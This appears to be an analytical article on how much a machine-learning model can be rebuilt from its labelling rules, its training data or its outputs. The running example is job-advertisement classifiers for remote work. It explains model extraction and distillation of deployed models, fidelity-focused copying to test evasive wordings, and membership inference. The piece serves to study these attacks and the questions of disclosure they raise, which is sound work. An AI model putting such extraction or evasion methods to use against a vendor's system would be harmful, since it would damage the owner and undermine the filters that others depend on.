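# Reverse engineering of machine-learning models: what labelling rules, training data and outputs reveal

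## Rules, data and trained models: what could be copied

Reverse engineering a machine-learning model means reconstructing the model, or a usable part of it, from whatever its owner has made available. In machine learning, developers get a program to do a task by giving it examples instead of writing out the steps. A company that sells such a program could keep secret the rules by which people or computers labelled the examples, the examples themselves, and the finished model. Companies often publish the rules and keep the rest secret. Whether that protects them depends on how much an outsider could rebuild from the rules alone, from the examples, and from the product's answers to their questions.

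### From a rule to a product

Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) built a program that decides whether a job advertisement offers work from home, which they used to track remote work in five English-speaking countries. Because they built it for research and not for sale, *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* describes stages of the work that a vendor would usually not disclose.

The process starts with a labelling rule, the instruction that fixes which answer an example should get. Hansen and colleagues wrote theirs as a question for human readers: does the text explicitly offer remote work on at least one day a week? The text is the input, and the yes or no answer is the label. The researchers split nearly 600 million job advertisements from the data firm Lightcast into 3.4 billion short passages and picked 10,000 of these for people to read.

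A quarter of the passages chosen for labelling contained standard phrases for remote work, a quarter contained looser words such as "remote" or "location", a quarter contained misleading phrases such as "nursing home" and "home repairs", and the last quarter was drawn at random from what remained. This selection can't be derived from the labelling rule, so someone who had only the rule would still have to work out which texts were worth labelling.

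Three readers labelled each passage, which gave 30,000 labels. The passages and their labels make up the training data. The training procedure started from DistilBERT, a small public language model with 66 million weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The researchers first trained it to fill in deleted words in 900,000 passages from job advertisements, so that it adapted to the genre, and then trained it to predict the readers' labels. The two stages took 15 hours of computing and cost $45.

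The finished model outputs the probability that a passage offers remote work. Hansen and colleagues count a passage as remote if its probability is above one half, and an advertisement as remote if any of its passages is. Muvdi, one of the team, runs a public page, *Remote Work Detection Application*, where anyone can type in a text and get the probability back.

A visitor to that page, like a customer of a commercial prediction service, can submit text and get a number back but cannot see the model's weights. A model that outsiders can use in this way is called a deployed model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes model extraction, in which people copy such a model by sending it queries and training a substitute on the replies.

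DistilBERT is a kind of copy, trained with the help of a larger model, BERT, which has 110 million weights. *Standard Occupation Classifier* (2025), a project that sorts job advertisements by occupation, uses DistilBERT because it takes less computing power to run. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The outputs are often probabilities, which carry more information than bare labels, since 0.55 and 0.99 would both come out as "yes". Distilling a competitor's deployed model is technically much the same operation, except that the owner may not have agreed to it.

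### How much a rule leaves to judgement

Some labelling rules are executable: a computer can apply them without help. Meisenbacher and Norlander (2023), in *Transforming Unstructured Text into Data with Context Rule Assisted Machine Learning (CRAML)*, used such rules to build several job-advertisement classifiers, including one for work from home. Each rule consists of a piece of text, a label and a priority, and a rule with a higher priority overrides one with a lower priority. A toy version might run:

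- "home": no (priority 0)
- "work from home": yes (priority 1)
- "work from home care facilities": no (priority 2)

The line for "home" excludes "homeland security" and "homework tutor", two irrelevant matches that Meisenbacher and Norlander mention. The line about care facilities handles an error that Hansen and colleagues report. The real work-from-home set needed 1,524 rules.

Anyone who runs the same rules over the same text gets the same labels. The labels still depend on judgements that the person who wrote the rules made in advance. The keyword list in *Remote Work* (2026), a study of remote work and product innovation, includes "video conference" and "home office". Another researcher might well have left both out, since many people make video calls from an office.

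Written guidelines for human raters leave more to the reader's judgment. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives readers instructions for classifying job advertisements. A job counts as remote if the employee does not regularly report to an employer's site. A company slogan about being "remote-first" counts as no information, and a reader's hunch about what such jobs are usually like is not evidence. Even with these careful instructions, a reader must decide what "regularly" covers. Hansen and colleagues asked only one question and admitted only readers who had made at most one error on a 20-passage test, but their readers still disagreed on 7.6% of the passages.

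Documents that describe how a chatbot should behave leave the most undecided. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. An invented line in that style is "Be candid about what you do not know, and help with what the user actually needs." Suppose a user pastes in a job advertisement that mentions "flexible working" and asks whether the job could be done from Spain. The line rules out a confident, made-up yes, but it still allows thousands of acceptable replies. Human raters, or another model standing in for them, have to judge which of two decent replies is better, and their verdicts become the labels.

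An outsider with an executable rule and a set of job advertisements can label them exactly as the vendor would have. An outsider with a guideline has to find readers to apply it, and their labels will differ from the vendor's on the hard cases. A behaviour document contains very few of the labelling decisions, since most of them are in the labels themselves.

Language models can apply a written guideline directly, which makes it more like an executable rule. Farahat gave a short written definition of remote work to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, and used its answers as labels for 35,618 LinkedIn advertisements. No human had to read the advertisements, but the labels then depended on how Qwen applied the definition, and it missed 55% of those that employers had themselves marked as remote. It tended to catch remote jobs when remote work was mentioned at the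 top of a short text and to miss them when it was mentioned once in a long one. A different model with the same instructions could easily miss different advertisements.

### What counts as recovering a model

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish several goals that the word "copy" covers. Here, O(x) is the original's answer to an input x, and C(x) is the copy's.

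- Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which C(x) is correct.
- Fidelity is the share of inputs on which C(x) = O(x), mistakes included.
- Functional equivalence means that C(x) = O(x) for every possible input, including inputs that nobody would ever send.

Recovering identical weights would be a stricter goal still, and Jagielski and colleagues explain why nobody can do it from outputs alone. In the common type of network they study, you can double the weights leading into one unit, halve those leading out of it, and get the same outputs. Many sets of weights therefore produce the same behaviour.

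Accuracy and fidelity can come far apart. Imagine a vendor whose model has picked up the habits of a crude keyword list, and answers yes whenever a text contains "home", "remote" or "telework". The ten texts below are invented, though some follow errors that Hansen and colleagues describe. (The Home Office is the British interior ministry.)

| Text in the advertisement | Correct answer | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
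|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully remote role | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Telework on Mondays and Fridays | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reports daily to our Leeds depot | no | no | no | no |
| Night shifts in the warehouse | no | no | no | no |
| Forklift licence essential | no | no | no | no |
| Home-based sales post, weekly travel | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Carer to work in nursing homes | no | yes | no | yes |
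| Home Office work permit needed | no | yes | no | yes |
| Work from home allowed? No | no | yes | no | yes |
| Do the job from wherever you like | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Correct out of ten** | | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| **Same as the original** | | | 5 | 10 |

Copy A is the better product, with nine correct answers to the original's six, but it matches the original on only five texts, the number expected from tossing a coin. Copy B is no better than the original at finding remote jobs, but it reproduces all the original's mistakes, so it is more useful for predicting what the vendor's filter will do with a particular advertisement. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) draws the same contrast: a thief who wants to stop paying for a service needs accuracy, while an attacker looking for weaknesses needs fidelity. Even Copy B may not be functionally equivalent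 to the original, because the two could label an eleventh text differently.

The gap between the original and the copy narrows as the original improves. Hansen and colleagues report that their model is right 98% of the time. If the original and the copy are both that accurate, they must give the same answer on at least 96% of inputs. The remaining inputs, up to 4%, can still matter a great deal to someone looking for a loophole.

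A copy can also match the original model on a high percentage of inputs and still be worthless. The model built by Hansen and colleagues outputs yes for just 2.27% of the passages from 2022 to mid-2026, so a copy that always output no would match it on nearly 98% of them. Jagielski and colleagues therefore define fidelity relative to a stated distribution of inputs, without which a fidelity figure means little.

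A copy's task accuracy depends on who decides the correct answer, so a copy can look inaccurate simply because it is judged by a different rule. Hansen and colleagues count a job with one remote day a week as remote, whereas Farahat's guideline puts a regular mix of office and home days in a separate category. When Farahat ran Hansen and colleagues' classifier on the LinkedIn advertisements, 54% of those it flagged as remote were not remote according to the employer's own entry, partly because of this difference in definition.

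### Three harms

People who worry about "exposing" a model may mean any of three harms, and someone would need something different to cause each one.

A rival may copy the product, as another data firm could do with the job-advertisement model to sell its own index of remote work. The rival needs a model that does the task accurately and has no use for the original's mistakes.

A user may try to evade the model. For example, an employer who wants an office job to appear under a "remote" filter might look for wording that makes the model label the job as remote. A faithful copy lets the employer test wordings in private, and Jagielski and colleagues note that tricks developed on a copy work on the original more often when the copy has high fidelity. If the vendor has published a keyword list, the employer may not need a copy.

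Meisenbacher and Norlander warn against releasing recent firm-level hiring data, because it could reveal a company's strategy to competitors or move its share price. A copied model can also help expose confidential data. Membership inference, an attack that tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data, works better on a copy that closely reproduces the original's confidence in its answers.

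A disclosure can be harmless in one of these respects and damaging in another. For example, a published keyword list might help evaders a great deal without leaking any data.

### The claim under test

Meisenbacher and Norlander released their labelling rules and nine classifiers built from licensed job advertisements, and argue that other researchers can check the work while the proprietary text stays protected. This is close to the usual case for partial disclosure, that a company can safely publish its labelling rules as long as its data stay secret. But their argument addresses only data leaks. It doesn't address copying by a rival, since they gave the classifiers away and had no product left to protect. They also point out that short snippets around the keywords are enough to build such a classifier, which is a problem for a vendor who relies on keeping a full archive of advertisements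 secret.

A vendor needs to know whether the labelling rules reveal the part of the model that was expensive to produce. Jagielski and colleagues cite a Google model that cost $61,000 per training run, and add that finding a good design often costs more than the final training. Collecting the data adds to the expense. Where training costs only $45, as it did for Hansen and colleagues, the price of computing does not prevent copying, and anything a vendor has to protect is in the texts, the labels and the know-how.

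The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish summaries of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that companies may be disclosing as little of value as they can to the public and competitors while still complying. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that the disclosures required by current rules fall short of the protections those rules are supposed to provide. If publishing labelling rules is safe, a regulator can require it and dismiss the objection that they are trade secrets. But if the labelling rules are safe to publish because they determine so little of what the model does, the regulator will also learn little from them.

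Outside researchers face the same problem when they want to check a model. In Farahat's study, the written definition given to Qwen was public and sensible, and about 95% of the advertisements Qwen flagged were remote according to their text. But the remote jobs it missed paid better than the ones it caught, so the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low. Farahat found this by checking a sample of the advertisements Qwen had not flagged, and nobody could have learned it from the definition.

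## Theory: what rules and data determine about a model

Farahat could compare Qwen's labels with what employers had entered, but someone trying to copy a vendor's model from a published rule usually has nothing to compare the copy with. If we know how closely the copy and the original each follow the rule, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate the most they can differ.

### A bound on disagreement

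Let r be the labelling rule, f the vendor's model and g the copy. Each takes an input x and returns a label. We assume for now that r gives one definite label for every input. Among the inputs that people submit when the model is in use, let dis(f, g) be the share on which f(x) and g(x) differ. Fidelity is then 1 − dis(f, g).

Suppose f and g give different labels to some text. They can't both match r on that text, so at least one of them departs from the rule there. Every disagreement between f and g therefore falls on an input where f departs from r or g does, which gives

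dis(f, g) ≤ dis(f, r) + dis(g, r).

Suppose model f follows a rule on 97% of inputs and model g follows it on 95%. They can disagree only where at least one of them departs from the rule, which is at most 3% + 5% = 8% of inputs. They must disagree on at least 5% − 3% = 2%, because f follows the rule on at least that share of inputs where g does not. The two models therefore agree on between 92% and 98% of inputs.

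With two possible labels and unrelated mistakes, agreement would be 92.3%, close to the bottom of the range. To get near 98%, the copy would have to repeat nearly all the vendor's departures from the rule, and the rule doesn't specify where those are.

Two models can disagree on as many points as the sum of their errors, which is the maximum possible. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, construct a set of 100 points for which four different models each make 25 errors and any two disagree on 50 points. In real data on criminal reoffending, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of people. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses the same inequality to put an upper limit on how many predictions can change when a company replaces one model with another.

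The bound doesn't depend on how the vendor trained f or on what data. If the rule is executable, an outsider can use the rule itself as the copy, without training a model. Then dis(g, r) is zero and the copy matches f on 97% of inputs, even if the vendor keeps its data secret. The more closely a product follows a published executable rule, the more accurately an outsider can copy it this way.

### When people read the rule differently

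A written guideline doesn't give one definite label for every input. Let r now be the vendor's reading of it and r′ the copier's, and suppose the two readings give the same label on 85% of inputs. The copier trains g to follow r′, which adds a term to the sum:

dis(f, g) ≤ dis(f, r) + dis(r, r′) + dis(r′, g) = 3% + 15% + 5% = 23%.

The guaranteed agreement falls from 92% to 77%, and the highest possible agreement falls to 93%, because the readings differ on 15% of inputs and the models' departures from their own readings can offset at most 8 points of that. Better training would not remove the disagreement, since two models that followed their respective readings perfectly would agree on exactly 85% of inputs. A modest number of the vendor's own labels on hard cases might help the copier more than a larger model would.

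A copier who misreads a guideline may not notice. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on vaguely described programming tasks, with ten programs per task. On a benchmark of basic Python problems, all ten programs behaved identically for between 50% and 73% of the vague tasks, even though the models often missed the intended meaning. So if a language model applied a guideline ten times and gave the same label each time, the copier would learn little about whether the vendor reads the guideline that way. The models missed the intended meaning less often on benchmarks whose descriptions included worked examples, which suggests that a guideline reveals more when it is published with examples.

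### High agreement on a rare label

As with Hansen and colleagues' model, a copy that always outputs "no" can score well when "yes" is rare. If a vendor's filter outputs "yes" for 1% of inputs, that copy will agree with it 99% of the time, which is higher than the best case in the 97% and 95% example.

The disagreement bound has the same weakness. A guarantee of 92% agreement allows disagreement on 8% of inputs, eight times as many as the filter flags, so the copy could miss every flagged input. Dividing the disagreement bound by the share of inputs flagged gives the largest fraction of flagged inputs that the copy can miss. If f flags 1% of inputs and g disagrees with f on at most 0.2%, then g misses at most a fifth of what f flags. If they can disagree on 1% or more, g could miss everything f flags.

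Cohen's kappa is a common correction. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each party uses each label, and divides by the most that the difference could be:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

For the copy that always answers no, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 99%, so kappa is zero.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) applies Cohen's kappa to the decisions of two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided which dogs were fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18. One vet rejected two dogs and the other rejected seven, but they both rejected only one of the same dogs. Agreement on rejections alone is twice the number of shared rejections divided by the two vets' combined total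 of rejections, which is 2/9, or 22%.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that both verdicts were about equally common, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Reports of a copy's fidelity should therefore also give the agreement on the rare label. If one of the two sets of labels being compared is the correct one, this agreement is the F1 score, which *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) recommends instead of accuracy when one label is much more common.

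### What the rule leaves out

The percentages so far all depend on which inputs the model receives in use, and the rule doesn't specify that. If f follows the rule on 99% of easy texts and 80% of hard ones, it follows the rule on 97.1% of all texts when nine in ten are easy, but on only 89.5% when half are. A copier who has the rule but doesn't know the mix of easy and hard texts can't work out which figure applies.

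Many rules also leave some inputs undecided. A pattern that looks for "work from home" gives no answer for a text that never mentions home, and two patterns may give opposite answers for the same text. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for such sets of rules, in which each rule can answer yes, answer no or abstain. The method runs all the rules over a large pool of unlabelled inputs and estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree and conflict. It then combines their answers into probable labels and trains a model on them. The model can label inputs on which every rule abstained, because it learns from other features of the text.

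Ratner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed set of rules is enough for accuracy to improve with the number of unlabelled inputs at the same rate as it would with hand-labelled ones. Their theorem gives a sufficient number of inputs, (356/ε²) × log(m/3ε), where m is the number of rules and ε is roughly the typical error in the estimated accuracy of a rule. For 2,000 rules, not many more than the 1,524 in Meisenbacher and Norlander's work-from-home set, and an error of 0.1, this is about 313,000 inputs. Halving the error raises it to about 1.35 million. A vendor who has published a good set of executable rules therefore risks a rival who could replace the secret labels with a large amount of unlabelled text.

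The conditions are hard to meet, though. In the simplest version, each rule labels 30% to 50% of inputs, gets 80% to 90% of those right, and makes its mistakes independently of the other rules. The rules' outputs must also contain all the information about the label that the text's features do. People tend to write overlapping rules that make mistakes on the same inputs. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) tested the approach on a real task where the rules were probably correlated. With equal amounts of data, hand labels gave an F1 score of 71.8 and rule-made labels gave 64.8, or 68.1 after a correction for the faulty assumptions.

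Even when the method works, it steers g towards the correct labels rather than towards f's mistakes. This can give a rival a good product. But in the 97% example, a copy that followed the rule perfectly would differ from f on exactly the 3% of inputs where f departs from the rule, and those are the inputs that someone trying to evade the filter would most like to know about.

### Two parties with the same inputs

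The copier might also obtain the vendor's unlabelled inputs. In *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2026) prove results about a cooperative version of this situation, in which two parties run the same training procedure on separate samples and want to get the same model.

A training procedure A is replicable if two runs on fresh samples, S and S′, from the same population almost always return an identical model, provided that both runs use the same random choices z:

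Pr[A(S; z) = A(S′; z)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

Here ρ is the permitted chance of failure, and the condition must hold for every population. This is so strict that some very simple tasks fail it. For example, if each job advertisement has a numerical score and the model answers yes above some cut-off, two parties with different samples will tend to put the cut-off in slightly different places. No procedure can make them match reliably for every population.

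A shared pool of unlabelled inputs removes the obstacle. In the cut-off example, both parties can agree to consider only cut-offs at scores in the shared pool, which gives them the same finite shortlist. Each then uses its own labelled examples to choose from the list, with a method designed to lead both to the same choice. Hopkins and colleagues show that this works for every family of models that can be learned in the standard theory.

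The cost depends on d, the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that models in the family can label in every possible combination. It also depends on α, how much worse than the family's best model the result may be. Leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Goal | Labelled examples per party | Shared unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate model | d/α² | none |
| An accurate model, identical for both parties | d²/(ρ²α²) | d/α |

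With d = 10 and both α and ρ at 0.1, the formulas give 1,000 labelled examples for accuracy alone, and a million labelled examples plus 100 shared unlabelled inputs for identical models. These figures reflect rates of growth, not literal counts, but they show that making models identical mainly requires more labelled examples. Hopkins and colleagues also prove that sharing more unlabelled inputs can't reduce the number of labelled examples needed. When some model in the family fits every label perfectly, as could happen with an executable rule, identical results may require fewer examples. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) proves that without a shared pool they still require more than accuracy alone, and leaves the exact number open.

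A copier may only need a model that matches the original on most inputs. Hopkins and colleagues call a procedure approximately replicable if, with high probability, the models from two runs differ on no more than a small share γ of inputs. Approximate replicability needs no shared pool, and for fixed ρ and γ the number of labelled examples grows with d instead of d².

The two parties need to share random choices to agree reliably on labels. Each party trains many models on fresh samples and calculates the percentage that vote yes on a given text. If one party gets 49% and the other 51%, a fixed cut-off of 50% would give opposite labels. The parties instead share a cut-off drawn at random between 0 and 100%, so in this example they disagree only if it lands between 49% and 51%, which happens 2% of the time.

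A vendor that wants to avoid being copied has no reason to share its random choices or use a procedure built for replication. The theorems assume two cooperating parties, so they don't guarantee the same result for an outsider. They do show that a fairly small shared pool of inputs can make exact agreement possible where it was impossible before. If the rule is executable, the copier can produce the million labels with almost no effort, as long as there are enough inputs to label.

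### The same rules and data can produce different models

Without such coordination, even the vendor might not get the same model by training twice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data resembling the training data. Those models may behave very differently on new kinds of input.

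The paper's simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, early case numbers grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the infectious period in days. Early data therefore determine the difference between the two rates but not the rates themselves. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with an infectious period of 10 days gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and a rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both settings fit the first weeks equally well, but the first implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second less than 5%. An arbitrary choice, such as the starting value of the search, determines which setting the training process returns.

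Large neural networks have far more weights than this and leave more room for arbitrary choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. All were right about 76% of the time on the standard test, but pairs of them disagreed on 16% of those images, and on 51% of a second set that showed similar objects in unusual settings. The disagreement bound for the standard test is 48%, well above the observed 16%, so the models shared many of their mistakes. On the second set they were right only about a quarter of the time, so the bound doesn't limit how often they could disagree.

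In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of language models trained with different seeds grew less alike during training. The predictions of large enough models then slowly grew more alike again, but those of smaller models never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

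Underspecification may hardly matter to a rival, because any of the equally accurate models would make a good product, but it matters much more to someone planning to test evasive wordings on a copy. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network mathematically and found that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to degrade one trained model, could triple its error while barely affecting another model with the same accuracy. Even a copy made from the right rules and data could therefore have a weakness that the original lacks.

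### A model that random data could have produced

In *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability*, Rass, König and colleagues (2021) consider an outsider who has a model, including its weights, and tries to infer its training data. They prove that the model's owner can usually take random data and find a "learning rule", a way of scoring errors during training, that produces the same model from those data. This kind of rule is unrelated to labelling rules.

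A small example shows the trick. Take a model with one weight, p, which predicts y = p × x, and let p be 10. Now make up two data points: y = 13 at x = 1, and y = 16 at x = 2. The model predicts 10 and 20, so it is off by 3 and −4. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the squared errors and would choose p = 9. But the owner could claim to have minimised the square of

4 × (first error) + 3 × (second error) = 4(13 − p) + 3(16 − 2p) = 100 − 10p.

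This is zero only at p = 10. With that score, the made-up data produce exactly the model that the outsider has.

The general proof uses a matrix to cancel out the model's errors on the decoy data, then turns the result into a proper measure of distance, which is zero only for a perfect fit. The construction works if no small change to the weights could, to a first approximation, remove all the errors at once. In the example, changing p moves the two predictions in the ratio 1 to 2, and the errors 3 and −4 are not in that ratio. The theorem guarantees only a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the weights would improve the score. Rass and colleagues tried the method on a regression with six weights, and training on random data recovered each weight to within 0.002.

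If an owner has never disclosed how training scored errors, the weights alone may not be enough to prove which data went into the model. The theorem doesn't help anyone copy a model, because the special score is calculated from the finished weights. An outsider who can see only the model's answers would first have to recover the weights, which is possible for some simple models by solving equations.

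The denial is also weaker in practice than in theory. Rass and colleagues admit that an owner who suddenly produces a strange error score will look suspicious, and that publishing the training procedure in advance rules out the denial. They don't claim that anyone could efficiently train a large neural network with such a score.

Under ordinary training, the owner would have to find different data that push the weights in the same direction at each step. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that two datasets that can replace each other perfectly in this way can produce exactly the same models. But *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods leave detectable traces. Replacing whole batches of training examples usually left the weights off by at least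 10,000 times the normal rounding noise between computers. Replacing a single example in a large batch sometimes brought the error much closer to that noise.

The theorem also doesn't show that a model keeps its training data private. Some other dataset could have produced the same model, but that dataset may be an unlikely explanation. If a model reproduces a long and unusual passage, few people would believe that it learned the passage from random data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that the usual statistical tests for whether a record was in the training data can't prove that it was, but that extracting the data from the model or planting marked examples before training can.

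Rass and colleagues also prove a simpler theorem by counting. If the training data contain more information than the model file can hold, more than one dataset must lead to the same model, so nobody can tell from the model alone which dataset was used. The argument does not apply to large models trained on small datasets. For example, Hansen and colleagues' model has 66 million weights, which take up roughly 260 megabytes at standard precision, while their 10,000 labelled passages would probably fit in a few megabytes.

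### What theory cannot settle

The 85% match between two readings of a guideline was an assumption. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three language models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Pairs of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. Most disagreements came from different interpretations of the document rather than carelessness. For example, the judges disagreed about whether a response that deliberately gives only some of the facts is still factual. Using these figures instead of 85% in the sum above would lower the guaranteed agreement to between about 60% and 69%. The study was designed to test the document's limits, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

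*BMMS* (2026) measured how often models break the hard constraints in their own developers' specifications. GPT-4o's rate was 22.5%, 35% or 42.5%, depending on which language model judged it, though there were only 40 test cases. The judges still ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so a vague rule can be good enough for comparing models even if it doesn't determine how often each one breaks it. Some of the obligations in the test also left out a qualifying clause from the original document. One kept a prohibition but dropped the exception for cases where obeying it would enable a worse harm. A copier who summarises a long specification could easily make the same mistake.

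Theory also can't settle how hard it is to get the inputs. The sample sizes in the theorems are based on the assumption that inputs can be drawn without effort from the population that the vendor serves. Hopkins and colleagues describe public unlabelled data as plentiful, which is fair for many kinds of text and images. But the inputs to a search engine or a chatbot are whatever its users type, and normally only the operator sees them all. An outsider can substitute public text, but will find it hard to check whether it has the right mix of easy and hard cases.

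## Experiments that build a model from rules alone

Someone who has a published rule still needs inputs to apply it to. Franchise documents are easy to get because state agencies post them online. Meisenbacher and Norlander downloaded 151,708 of them from California for a public, start-to-finish test of Context Rule Assisted Machine Learning (CRAML), the method behind their job-advertisement classifiers. They looked for "no-poach" clauses, which stop one franchise from recruiting another's workers. These clauses tend to hold down wages, and most academics and policymakers didn't know about them until a working paper described them in 2017.

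### From keywords to a classifier

CRAML turns rules into a model in five steps.

1. The researcher picks keywords. For the franchise documents these were "hire", "recruit", "employ" and "solicit", with a few more added later.
2. The software cuts out every passage that contains a keyword, along with a fixed number of words on either side (the context window). Meisenbacher and Norlander settled on six words each way, so a passage has at most 13 words.
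3. The researcher studies the most common phrases in these passages and writes rules for them, giving each rule a priority.
4. The software applies the rules to the passages, which produces labelled training data.
5. A standard learning method trains a classifier on those labels.

Most of the human work is in the third step, because researchers keep finding exceptions to the rules. In a draft of the franchise rules, "may not hire" counted as a no-poach phrase, but "may not hire an applicant who has a felony" did not. The finished set had more than 500 rules and covered six kinds of clause. A third researcher then labelled 706 passages by hand and agreed with the rules on 91% of them.

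Meisenbacher and Norlander tried four learning methods on the rule-made labels. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, did best, with an F1 of 0.97. Naive Bayes, the simplest method, scored 0.74. Because the rules were also used to determine which passages counted as no-poach clauses, the 0.97 measures how well the classifier agreed with the rules, not how often it was right about the contracts.

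The disagreement bound gives a rough estimate of how often the classifier would match the independent reader. The classifier matched the rules on 99% of passages, and the rules matched the reader on 91%. If both figures held for the same passages, the classifier would match the reader on between 90% and 92% of them. The figures came from different samples, so this is only an estimate, but it is much less impressive than 0.97.

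Meisenbacher and Norlander also compared the classifier with the rules on nearly 13,000 whole filings and got an F1 of 0.95. The classifier missed only 22 filings that the rules had flagged, which isn't very surprising, since its training data included every passage in the corpus that the rules had marked as no-poach. It also flagged 672 filings that the rules had not. Many of these contained related language, such as clauses that applied a no-poach ban only to certain employees, and a regulator might well want to see them.

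An outsider with the rules and the public filings can reproduce the labels without the classifier. Doing so is useful mainly for finding wordings that the rules don't cover.

### Rules written from licensed text

The nine job-advertisement classifiers came from the same process, but it used licensed advertisements whose full text stayed confidential. They detect topics such as union jobs, visa sponsorship and work from home. Employers ask for citizenship in only a few ways, so that classifier needed only 63 rules, while the one for work from home needed 1,524.

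Publishing the longer rule sets may reveal confidential text. Research assistants labelled the most common 13-word passages by hand, and the researchers drafted the work-from-home rules from those passages. Meisenbacher and Norlander describe the rules as "increasingly lengthy". CRAML allows a rule to be as long as the passage it came from. A rule that matches exact text is useful only if those words occur in the corpus, so a long rule of this kind is likely to be a fragment of somebody's advertisement.

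Even if each of the 1,524 rules were 13 words long, the file would contain fewer than 20,000 words. Because the rules came from the most common passages, most are probably stock phrases that many employers use, and few would identify a company.

The greater drawback for a vendor of publishing such a file is that it reveals how employers usually phrase an offer of remote work, and which misleading phrases are common enough to need an exception. A rival couldn't learn this from a one-line guideline such as "remote at least one day a week" and would otherwise have to read thousands of advertisements. A long list of executable rules is therefore partly a summary of the data, so publishing it discloses more than the company's definitions.

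Meisenbacher and Norlander trained the nine classifiers on licensed passages, so the classifiers don't show what a rival could do with the rules alone. A rival would need other advertisements, which may not be hard to find. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) describes a University of Virginia comparison of two large collections, one from the commercial vendor Lightcast and one from the non-profit National Labor Exchange (NLx). The number of advertisements per region in one collection correlated with the number in the other at 0.996. Lightcast had 24% more advertisements in the sample, but 29% of its entries were duplicates, compared with 6% for the NLx.

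Meisenbacher and colleagues also reused the nine classifiers on more than 155 million NLx advertisements. The classifiers now form one module, JobTag, of a free toolkit for analysing job advertisements. JobTag first looks for a keyword such as "union", then uses the surrounding words to decide whether the advertisement means a labour union or, say, a credit union. The table of accuracy scores for the toolkit's other trained models doesn't include JobTag. The classifiers were therefore easy to reuse, but their accuracy on recent advertisements is much less clear.

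### Noisy rules in place of labels

The *Data Programming* method is a form of weak supervision, which trains a model on labels from cheap but error-prone sources, such as keyword patterns, old databases or other models. Snorkel, the best-known weak supervision software, grew out of *Data Programming*.

An example with three rules shows how the software can estimate the rules' accuracy without any correct labels. Suppose each rule answers yes or no on every text and makes mistakes independently of the others. If a rule is right with probability a, its edge over a coin toss is defined as 2a − 1. For any two rules, the share of texts on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their edges.

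Say that rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of texts, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. The differences between agreement and disagreement are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the square of rule 1's edge:

(0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

Assuming rule 1 does better than chance, its edge is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for rule 2 and 70% for rule 3. But if two rules share a keyword and make the same mistakes, they agree more often than the calculation assumes, so it overestimates their accuracy.

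The Snorkel team reported in 2017 that models trained on such labels came within 3.6%, on average, of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. The 2021 comparison described earlier found a gap of seven F1 points. Hand labels were better in both cases, but the advantage was often too small to protect a vendor whose rules were public.

A large language model can now serve as one of the noisy labellers. But small models trained on automatic labels are still cheaper to run on very large collections, which is one reason Meisenbacher and colleagues chose them for the NLx advertisements.

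Their tool for finding skill requirements shows how misleading the usual scores can be. The researchers compared sentences from 100,000 advertisements with public lists of skills, mainly the European classification ESCO. They used the most similar sentences as about 250,000 positive examples and the least similar as about 250,000 negative ones. A small language model trained on these examples reached an F1 of 0.98 on held-out examples.

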